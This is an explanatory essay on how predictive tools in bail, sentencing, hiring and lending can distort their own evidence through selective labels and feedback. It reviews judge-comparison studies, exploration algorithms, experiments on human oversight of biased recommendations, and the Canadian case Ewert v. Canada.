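
Courts often assign cases according to who is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. A lenient judge therefore releases some people like those a strict judge detains, and the outcomes of the people released are known. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used this to evaluate predictions even though the outcomes for detained defendants were missing.

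The second of these papers covers 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Among cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' characteristics did not appear to vary with the judge's leniency. The researchers sorted judges into five groups by release rate. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest group's rate was 22.3 percentage points lower.

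They trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates, the only risk that New York law allowed judges to consider. They then took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to detain the riskiest of them, on paper, until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. This procedure, called contraction, only adds detentions, so it doesn't require knowing what detained people would have done if released. Finally, they compared the missed court dates that remained with those under the stricter judges.

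| Compared with the most lenient judges | Extra defendants detained | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient judges | 6.6 percentage points | 9.9% |
| Algorithm, for the same fall | 2.8 percentage points | 9.9% |
| Algorithm, for the same number detained | 6.6 percentage points | 20.1% |

The algorithm would have chosen all the extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, while the judges chose only a third of theirs from that group. Averaged over the four stricter groups of judges, the algorithm would have needed 48% as many extra detentions for the same effect.

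Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated replacing all the judges' decisions with the algorithm's, and estimated about 25% fewer missed court dates at the same release rate. That estimate is less reliable because they had to fill in outcomes for people the judges had detained.

They built their algorithm to examine the judges, and it was not in use. A court could test its own tool's scores in the same way. If high-scoring defendants released by lenient judges return to court more often than their scores imply, the tool is probably overestimating the risk of similar people whom strict judges detain. One comparison shows an error, and repeating it for later years would show whether the error is growing.

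A related method estimates what would happen if a judge released everyone. Suppose 20% of released defendants commit misconduct when judges release 70% of defendants, 22% when they release 80%, and 24% when they release 90%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 26%, so 26 of every 100 defendants would commit misconduct if all were released. The strictest judges release 70 of the 100, and 14 of those commit misconduct. The other 12 must be among the 30 they detain, which means 18 of the 30 would not have committed misconduct if released.

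Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied this method to 595,186 New York City cases and 268 judges. They built an algorithm that did not use race and set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate. It recommended release 7.9 percentage points less often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct (a missed court date or new arrest). A simpler model resembling a widely used pretrial tool had a gap of 6.7 points. In their 2022 paper, they applied the method to the judges' decisions and attributed 4.2 points of a 6.8-point racial gap in release rates to unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

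Selective labels made surprisingly little difference to the estimate for the algorithm. When the researchers used only released defendants, the gap was only 1.2 points lower, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. This is good evidence that a test can still be useful when some outcomes are missing. But New York released almost three quarters of its defendants, whereas an employer that rejects most applicants lacks outcomes for most of them.

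The comparison can also help locate the source of a problem. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) estimates how much each input to a linear score differs between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. It then multiplies each difference by the input's weight and adds up the results. If Black defendants averaged half a conviction more, and each conviction added two points, convictions would contribute one point to the gap. Scores from a conventional model were 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher for Black defendants, and nearly all the inputs contributed. The paper also builds an algorithm without these differences. Because this algorithm also corrects for the missing outcomes of detained defendants, its predictions were more accurate, with a mean squared error 12.1% lower than the conventional model's.

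A reviewer worried about feedback through criminal records would want to know which inputs to examine. However, the result does not show why the records differ. The cause could be earlier detentions or unequal policing that has nothing to do with a tool.

All these comparisons depend on similar cases going to different judges. Contraction also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using information missing from the data, such as a defendant's manner in court. Extrapolation needs some judges with very high release rates, and its result depends on the shape of the line. Many judge comparisons also assume average monotonicity, which means roughly that each defendant's chance of detention tends to rise with the strictness of the judge. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows, in a model, how this assumption can fail when judges see and interpret evidence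 differently. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's method does not need it.

If every judge detains a certain type of defendant, comparing judges cannot show what those defendants would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding such cases to the data on the assumption that experts who agree are right. This may be reasonable where the agreement reflects expertise, but if the judges agree because they all follow the same score, the added data would only repeat the score's errors.

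Employers can compare recruiters in the same way. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied a large American company that assigned applications to recruiters at random. Applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better in the later stages than those who got past lenient ones, so the extra rejections apparently didn't improve the quality of those who remained. Software that applies one cut-off to everybody removes the differences that make this comparison possible. An employer that uses it needs to create some variation, or look for cut-offs that differed between jobs or years.

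### Trying people the system would reject

The most direct way to learn about rejected applicants is to give some of them a chance. An employer can choose them at random or choose those it expects to learn the most from. Li and colleagues tested the second approach on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, made between January 2016 and April 2019. The company rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, and only 10% of interviews led to a hire.

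The study compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms. A conventional model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of getting and accepting an offer, and the other algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 20%. The data include hundreds of people like the first applicant, whose estimated range is 18% to 22%, but few like the second, whose range is 5% to 35%. The algorithm with the bonus ranks applicants by the top of their range, so it selects the second for an interview. As results come in, the range narrows and the bonus shrinks.

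| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The conventional algorithm kept learning from the people it selected, but it more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The exploring algorithm raised that share and still did much better than the recruiters. Its hiring rate was five percentage points below the conventional algorithm's, which gives some idea of how much exploration might lower that rate.

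This was a simulation using old records. Li and colleagues could update the algorithms only with applicants the company had interviewed, and they estimated the hiring rates in the table by giving more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the algorithms' choices. This weighting is more plausible here than in bail, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that was missing from the data. A bigger limitation is that the study counted being hired as success, so if interviewers were biased, the algorithms learned from that bias. Job performance ratings were available for only a small group of hires. Among them, higher algorithm scores seemed to go with better ratings.

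For finding good candidates, choosing the most informative people makes sense. For measuring how many capable people the system rejects, a random sample is better because it represents the whole rejected group. The difficulty is the number of people required. In the example, 20 of A's 50 rejected applicants were capable, or 40%, and 51 of B's 90, or about 57%. The standard formula for comparing two rates p₁ and p₂ is

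n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of people needed in each group. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. With rates of 0.40 and 0.567, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.486 / 0.0278, or about 137 people per group.

The employer rejected only 50 people from A and 90 from B. Even if it hired them all, it would have too few to tell reliably whether the gap was due to chance or likely to recur among future applicants. At ten trial hires from each group per year, it would need 14 years to collect enough data, and the system is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Fourteen similar employers using the same version could collect enough in one year if they measured success in the same way.

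A small employer can test a simpler claim. Suppose the vendor claims that at most 10% of the people its system rejects from B could do the job, and the employer hires ten of them on trial, chosen at random. If the vendor is right, the chance that four or more succeed is about 1%. If the true rate is 57%, the chance is about 92%, so ten trial hires would probably be enough to refute the claim. They would not show whether B fares worse than A.

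Random approval can take a long time to reach small groups. Chien and colleagues consider a group that makes up 1% of the people a lender refuses. If the lender refuses 100 people in each round and then approves one of them at random, it can expect to wait 100 rounds for the first person from that group. In one of their simulations, the excluded group was 15% of the population. Its approval rate over twelve rounds was 14.6% when the lender randomly approved 1% of refusals, zero when it didn't, and 58.6% when the lender had started with representative data.

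They also tested recourse, which means telling rejected people what they could change to pass. In the same simulation, it raised the group's approval rate to 41.6%. Recourse gives people more control than a lottery, but it works badly if they can raise their score without improving the underlying ability, for example by adding keywords to a résumé. It is also a poor test of whether the original rejections were correct, because the people who eventually pass have changed since they were rejected. Defendants can do little with it because they can't change their age or past convictions.

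### Does the score itself change the outcome?

Testing whether a low score makes someone perform worse requires giving similar people different scores, so hiring rejected people is not enough. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. People with high and low scores normally differ in many ways, but with random assignment they differ only by chance, so a significant difference in outcomes can be attributed to the prediction and what people did in response to it.

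A court or employer could use the method to discover an outcome loop before anyone trains or deploys a model. It works best when the effect is large. In Gower-Winter and Krempl's simulations, ten people per group were enough to detect very large effects, but 10,000 were too few when the two predictions led to almost the same outcomes. They use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that a given sample is too small to detect. The method also assumes that the prediction affects everyone in the same way. If a high score helps some people and harms others, the effects can cancel out.

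Their formula for the minimum sample doesn't account for statistical power. For a gap of 40% against 57%, it gives about 69 people per group instead of 137. A study with 69 people per group would miss the gap about half the time, so anyone planning a real test should use the larger number.

Hyatt and Barnes's trial of intensive supervision was close to such a test. A probation service would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in hearings for technical violations as large as the one they found. An employer could run a milder test than inventing scores by hiding the real scores of half its new hires, chosen at random, from their managers. If low scorers did worse only where managers knew the scores, the managers' reactions would be the likely reason.

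### Is it lawful and ethical to select people at random?

In hiring, there is a fairly strong case for selecting some applicants at random. An interview takes some staff time and an afternoon of the applicant's time, and many employers already choose almost arbitrarily among applicants they can't tell apart. But an interview shows only how well someone interviews. To observe job performance, the employer must hire people, and Chien and colleagues warn that those selected at random may suffer from job insecurity if the work does not suit them. Some may have left a secure job to accept. A fixed-term trial, paid normally and described honestly, would reduce that risk. Creating extra places for the trial would also avoid taking jobs from applicants who passed the screening.

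American employment law does not in itself prevent employers from learning about rejected applicants. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits practices that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification, even if the employer did not intend it. A lottery that gives every rejected applicant the same chance of a trial place does not use race or sex. Reserving trial places for group B would be much riskier, because interview slots set by race or sex often face legal challenges, as Li and colleagues note. Their exploring algorithm had no such slots, but its main version used race and sex as inputs. A version without those inputs still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

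The law may give employers a reason to explore. The 2022 paper by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull cites *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) for the rule that a policy related to productivity can still be illegal if another policy would reasonably achieve the same goal with less disparity. A rejected applicant might argue that an exploring algorithm is such an alternative. The employer could answer that the exploring algorithm produces fewer hires per interview, as it did in Li and colleagues' simulation.

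Random decisions are harder to justify in courts because they affect liberty and the safety of other people. Detaining someone at random would be indefensible, and it would not help, since no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Random release would provide the missing data, but the victims of any resulting crimes would never have agreed to take part in an experiment. It would also leave some defendants in jail while identical defendants went home. Chien and colleagues suggest that random decisions based on predicted reoffending might violate the Fourteenth Amendment right to equal treatment.

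Yet chance already partly determines which judge a defendant gets. Courts can learn from the differences between judges without adding to the unfairness, which is the main reason to prefer comparisons of judges. A county with only two judges would have to pool its data with other counties. Courts can also learn from changes in policy. When a court raises the score at which it recommends detention, people who score between the old and new thresholds go home, and their outcomes show whether the old threshold was too strict. The reviewer would have to rule out the effects of other changes made at the same time, and could use the log for this too.

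Courts and prisons can also run randomised experiments without randomising who is released. If a training programme has too few places for all the suitable prisoners, the prison can allocate places by lottery and see how people with different scores respond. A court can send text reminders to a random half of released defendants and check whether they help high scorers miss fewer hearings. Neither experiment shows what detained defendants would have done if released, but both help to separate a person's risk from the effects of how the institution treats them.

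## Can the judge or recruiter who uses the score notice the problem?

Laws and court rules often rely on the person who makes the final decision to catch a predictive system's mistakes. That person can catch some of them, such as a score calculated from the wrong defendant's record. Feedback problems are harder to catch because they appear in patterns across many cases and in the outcomes of people the organisation turned away, neither of which a judge or recruiter normally sees.

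### What one reviewer can see

In the earlier example of a screening tool that discouraged women, the number of female applicants fell from 100 in the first year to 40 in the third. If ten recruiters share the work equally, each sees ten women in the first year and four in the third, a drop that could easily be luck. Even if women were applying as often as before, a recruiter who saw 14 women across those two years would see four or fewer of them in the third year about 9% of the time. For the employer as a whole, the chance of such a drop is less than one in a million. Each recruiter would therefore have at most a vague impression of a change that would be clear to anyone who added up all ten recruiters' cases.

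Recruiters may also hear little about how their choices turn out. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines Jobindex, a Danish job portal whose recruiters search a CV database and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Jobindex knows whether these people reply, which 71% never do, but not whether employers hire them. The company trained its recommendation software on the same replies, which exist only for people a recruiter chose to contact.

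In 1978, the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth explained how people can become confident in poor judgement. People tend to assess their own skill by how often the candidates they accept succeed. That rate leaves out the good candidates they rejected. It also depends on how good the candidates were to begin with, and on whether being accepted helps them succeed, for example through training.

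The example of groups A and B shows how misleading the success rate can be. Of the 200 applicants, 120 could do the job. A recruiter who hired 60 applicants at random would get about 36 capable people, or 60%. If training then turned half of the other 24 into good workers, 48 of the 60 would succeed, or 80%. That is almost the same as the 82% the employer got with its screening system, so the recruiter would have good reason to believe they were good at choosing people.

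Occasionally an outside event shows how rejected applicants would have done. In 1979, new legislation required a University of Texas medical school in Houston to take 50 extra students. The school had already rejected these students, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. *Belief in the unstructured interview* reports that, by the end of medical school and one postgraduate year, they did not differ meaningfully from the students accepted first in dropout rates, academic or clinical performance, or honours. The interviewers could not have learned this from the students they had chosen.

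Judges get feedback that is lopsided as well as incomplete. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but never about a detained defendant who would have returned for trial. Stevenson and Doleac interviewed judges in Virginia for *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), and many said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a similar imbalance in bail judges' decisions in a mid-Atlantic city. After hearing a case in which police had arrested someone for serious violence during pretrial release, the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct.

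Reoffending is also hard to predict, so a few outcomes are weak evidence of whether a judgement was sound. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded predictions for 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978. Their predictions' correlation with reoffending 20 years later was only about 0.2, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Statistical models may do no better. Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in Virginia, even under ideal conditions. Even a judge who knew every outcome would therefore struggle to tell from a handful of cases that a score had become distorted.

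### Recruiters who receive biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a biased system from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) began with 528 people in Italy and Germany, who added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers used the results to train two versions of software that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

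They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided without software, a third used the fair version and a third used the generic one. The software showed a grade for each characteristic, including gender and nationality, and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also told those using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

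Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic version as often as their colleagues followed the fair one, though neither group followed its version closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But even this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals without software favoured women, those with the fair version showed no gender preference, and those with the generic version favoured men. The generic version also turned choices against Italians, and the fair version did not reduce bias by nationality.

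The professionals had a financial reason to go along with the discrimination, since most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever version of the software they had. Thirteen took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and complained that they received no feedback on its performance or their own. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, Joint Research Centre, 2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Such data could reveal a habit of favouring one nationality, but they could not show how people who were never hired would have performed.

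In an American experiment, participants followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers gave similar qualifications to the candidates they compared by race, and signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural groups. The AI advice was simulated. Some of it matched the racial preference that the researchers had measured in real language models, and some showed a stronger or reversed preference.

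With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the advice matched common stereotypes or contradicted them, so participants were probably following the advice rather than using it to justify their own prejudices. Hiring experience did not appear to reduce the effect. Even participants who considered the advice poor or unimportant were sometimes influenced by it.

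The two experiments measured reliance differently, so the 55% and the 90% are not directly comparable. The European professionals could also weigh the software's grade against visible differences in candidates' education or interview scores. The American participants had little to weigh against the advice because their candidates were about equally good, which also made each recommendation reasonable. The bias appeared only in the pattern across recommendations, and no participant saw more than two rounds of biased advice.

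Kaya and Bogers's study of Jobindex is more encouraging about recruiters. Since 2023, Jobindex's software has suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters can consult the list or skip it before searching the database themselves. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each way of choosing candidates, Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so a figure below 1 means women were under-represented.

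| How Jobindex chose candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who consulted the list: all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
| – candidates from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates from their own later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters therefore reduced the software's bias, and the lists were most balanced when recruiters both consulted its suggestions and searched for themselves. But recruiters chose which vacancies to use the software for, often based on the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill, so differences between vacancies could explain part of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. The comparison also includes everyone with an available CV, whether or not they were qualified for the job.

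The recruiters probably did not notice the bias they were reducing. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. But Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results, so recruiters may have preferred some women's CVs for other reasons. They might also have needed time to reduce the bias. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.69 for the candidates whose search results they viewed and 0.81 for those they contacted. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy during busy periods.

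Kaya and Bogers suspect that the software learned its preference for men from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, Jobindex had a feedback problem, because the software preserved a bias from earlier decisions after the company had removed its likely source. A recruiter looking at 100 anonymous candidates could hardly have detected this. The researchers found the imbalance by combining more than two years of records and inferring gender from first names where people had not stated it.

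### What judges do with risk scores

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on courts and concludes that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, but an override doesn't necessarily mean that the judge has found an error.

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative sentence. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores had some influence, but fewer than half of all offenders recommended for an alternative sentence received one. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson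 and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores had reduced reoffending.

Many of the departures helped young defendants, who receive high scores because young people reoffend more often. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' risk of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Simulations suggest the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so these judges may have accepted the scores as accurate and still thought prison was wrong. In the 2024 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac also interpret the departures as a sign that judges had other objectives.

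Judges' discretion can also add to bias. In the Virginia courts where the scores had the most influence, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Many tools count earlier sentences, so a judge who overrides scores unevenly can widen the gap in later scores.

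Angelova and colleagues measured whether overrides made decisions more accurate. They studied a mid-Atlantic city with a locally developed tool and about 60 bail judges who worked in rotation. Between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They filled in the missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges.

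About 90% of judges did worse than the tool. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. Angelova and colleagues mention a similar finding by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires.

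The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to come from how they used information that was not among the tool's inputs. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state.

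In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received the PSA's recommendation in a random selection of bail hearings. In each hearing, the judge decided whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers counted two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have attended court and avoided arrest without it, and not requiring it from someone who then missed court or was arrested again.

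Nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But random assignment makes the hearings with and without the PSA alike on average, so about the same number of every 100 people, q, would do well on a signature bond in both. With the PSA, judges give such bonds to 60 people who do well and 15 who don't, and without it to 58 who do well and 16 who don't. An error is a signature bond for someone who doesn't do well, or cash bail for someone who would have. That makes 15 + (q − 60) errors with the PSA and 16 + (q − 58) without it. Subtracting one from the other cancels q and leaves three fewer errors per 100 people with the PSA.

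In the real trial, seeing the PSA's recommendation made judges somewhat more likely to agree with it but did not significantly reduce their errors. Their decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of hearings when they hadn't seen it and 24.5% when they had. Following the PSA automatically would have led to worse decisions, whether measured by missed court dates or new violent offences, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. These results come from interim data covering 1,891 hearings.

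This result and the finding that most judges do worse than a tool can both be true, because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a tool at the same release rate, which tests how well each ranks people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still make more errors if its cut-off is too strict. The two places also had different tools and judges.

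Judges may also follow a tool for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. One explanation is that judges risk less blame when they release someone on official advice. In Virginia, the tool for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet sentences for these offenders became shorter overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have given judges political cover to be lenient.

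Public pressure can make judges more likely to follow a tool's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. If judges follow advice partly to protect themselves, their agreement with a tool is poor evidence that they have checked it.

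Overrides can help detect feedback. When a judge releases someone the tool would detain, the court can learn what that person does after release, which it would not otherwise have observed. Each judge sees only a few such cases, but someone reviewing the whole system can combine them, while accounting for how judges chose the exceptions.

### Does human oversight protect anyone?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions. Others emphasise that officials must keep their discretion or be meaningfully involved. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to do something that, according to most research, they cannot do reliably.

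One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People may follow bad advice, or they may fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The second mistake is especially relevant to feedback problems, since a system that has gradually shut out a group will not normally alert anyone. Green also cites research in which explanations of a system's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. He finds that people usually make the decision worse when they depart from a system's advice.

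Green also argues that these policies can do harm, because an agency can justify a flawed tool by promising that a person will check it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. In his example, *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court was concerned about errors and bias in COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. Green thinks that if a tool is safe only when people override it often, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He would also require public approval before an agency adopts a tool.

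Later studies support much of this. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, for example, a warning and the power to override were not enough to prevent discrimination. But some reviewers do add information. A tenth of the bail judges outperformed their tool, and Dane County's judges made fewer errors than they would have by following the PSA's recommendations. Green himself mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Requiring such people to follow the tool would lose the information they add.

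Supporters of human oversight can also argue that better design and training would help more reviewers. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, some participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, before screening résumés. Taking the test made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. The Jobindex results suggest that giving recruiters time to do their own searches may help too.

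Both remedies warrant caution. Wilson and colleagues measured choices soon after the test, so their results don't show whether the effect would last through months of routine work. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Better software may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better.

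A court also can't easily identify its best judges and put them in charge of overrides. The accurate and inaccurate judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, although the accurate ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. To tell them apart, the researchers needed more than three years of records and a way to estimate the missing outcomes. A court therefore needs someone to examine many decisions together, both to identify skilled reviewers and to find feedback.

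Green's argument is strongest against policies that treat the frontline reviewer as the safeguard against a biased system. It is weaker against letting people make the final decision, and he does not propose ending that practice. A judge can learn that a defendant missed court because of a hospital stay, and a recruiter can see that an unusual career has given someone the right skills. Neither needs to understand the system's history to correct individual errors like these.

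None of these studies directly tested whether reviewers can notice feedback. In the hiring experiments, people made a few choices with a system that did not learn from those choices. The court studies cover years of decisions, but they measure how judges responded to scores and how accurate they were, not whether they realised that a tool was changing its own evidence. A direct test could have recruiters use a simulated system for several rounds, with their choices determining who applied next and how the system scored those applicants, and then ask the recruiters what had gone wrong. Showing half of them totals from everyone's cases would help measure how much of the difficulty comes from seeing too few cases.

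Frontline reviewers might do better in such a test if they could report what they found odd, even without knowing the cause. A recruiter may notice that graduates of a nearby college have stopped applying. A probation officer may know that someone broke a rule only because a curfew clashed with a night shift. The records might show only a smaller applicant pool and another violation. If reviewers write a short note when they override a score or see something strange, a system-level reviewer can check whether the same thing is happening elsewhere.

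## Who should be responsible for the review: the user organisation, the vendor or an outsider?

Finding a feedback problem requires records of many decisions, and correcting it requires the power to change the system. Few potential reviewers have both. A vendor may know exactly how its model has changed but not what later happened to the people it scored, while a journalist can report a problem but can't make anyone fix it.

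| Candidate | Data they hold | What they can change | What finding a problem brings them | Legal duty to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User organisation | Cases or applications, decisions, outcomes of people selected | Cut-offs, release policies, whether to use the tool | Better decisions, but also evidence for people who sue | Varies by place; often only a duty not to discriminate |
| Vendor | The model, its versions and training data | The model, for every customer at once | A better product, but lost sales and possible lawsuits | Few explicit duties in the US, but possible liability |
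| Paid outside auditor | Whatever the client hands over | Nothing directly | A reputation for rigour, but perhaps a lost client | Set by contract or an audit law |
| Regulator | Whatever they can legally demand | Can order changes or sue | No lost sales, but work for limited staff and sometimes political trouble | To enforce the law, with discretion over priorities |
| Independent researcher or journalist | Public records, or data an organisation agrees to share | Nothing directly | A publication, but perhaps lost access | None |

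American federal law has no general rule requiring employers to test their hiring software, so judges have had to use older laws on accurate records, due process and discrimination to work out who is responsible. New York City, however, requires audits of some tools, and EU law places monitoring duties on both vendors and user organisations.

### Ewert v. Canada: eighteen years without a study

Jeffrey Ewert is serving two life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder. He is Métis, a member of one of the country's Indigenous peoples. In April 2000 he began to complain that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, was scoring him with tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerned five such tools, one that assessed psychopathy and four that estimated the risk of violent or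 sexual reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. Staff considered some of the scores when they set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

The service was well placed to investigate because it had already tested other tools on Indigenous prisoners and stopped using them for that group. It told Ewert it would ask an outside body for an opinion on these tools, but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint because it was reviewing its tools, and judges then dismissed his first legal challenge partly because that review was still under way. When the rest of his case came to trial in 2015, the judge saw no evidence that the service had completed the research.

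By law, the service must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. An appeal court thought Ewert had to prove that the tools were probably inaccurate for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It asked only whether the service had taken reasonable steps to check, and found that the service had known of the concern since 2000 and done nothing to confirm that the tools were valid. To keep using them, the service would at least have to study whether, and by how much, they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners.

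Justices Rowe and Côté shared the concern about the service's inaction but dissented on this point. They took "information" to mean facts such as a prisoner's age, criminal record or behaviour in prison. The next part of the section lets prisoners correct errors in their files, and they thought the word should have the same meaning in both places. On their reading, the service had to record test scores correctly but did not have to find out whether the tests worked. A prisoner who objected to a decision could file a grievance and then ask a court to review it.

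The dissent's approach of having courts review individual decisions would be a poor way to find a feedback problem, because each court would see only one prisoner's score. The two dissenting judges had a better point when they worried that courts might interfere too much in running prisons. The majority partly addressed that concern by letting the service design the research.

Ewert lost his constitutional claims, including one of discrimination. His own expert thought the tools were probably culturally biased but could not say whether the bias was tolerable or severe, so the court had no proof that they overestimated anyone's risk. Only the kind of research the service had neglected could have provided it. If the statute had not required the service to check the tools, its failure to check them would have protected it completely.

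The study the court required could still miss feedback. As the judges noted, a prisoner whose risk is overestimated may lose the chance of gradual release on parole. If people released without that support reoffend more often, their outcomes will make the high scores look accurate for every group. A feedback review would also need to compare similar prisoners released with and without gradual parole.

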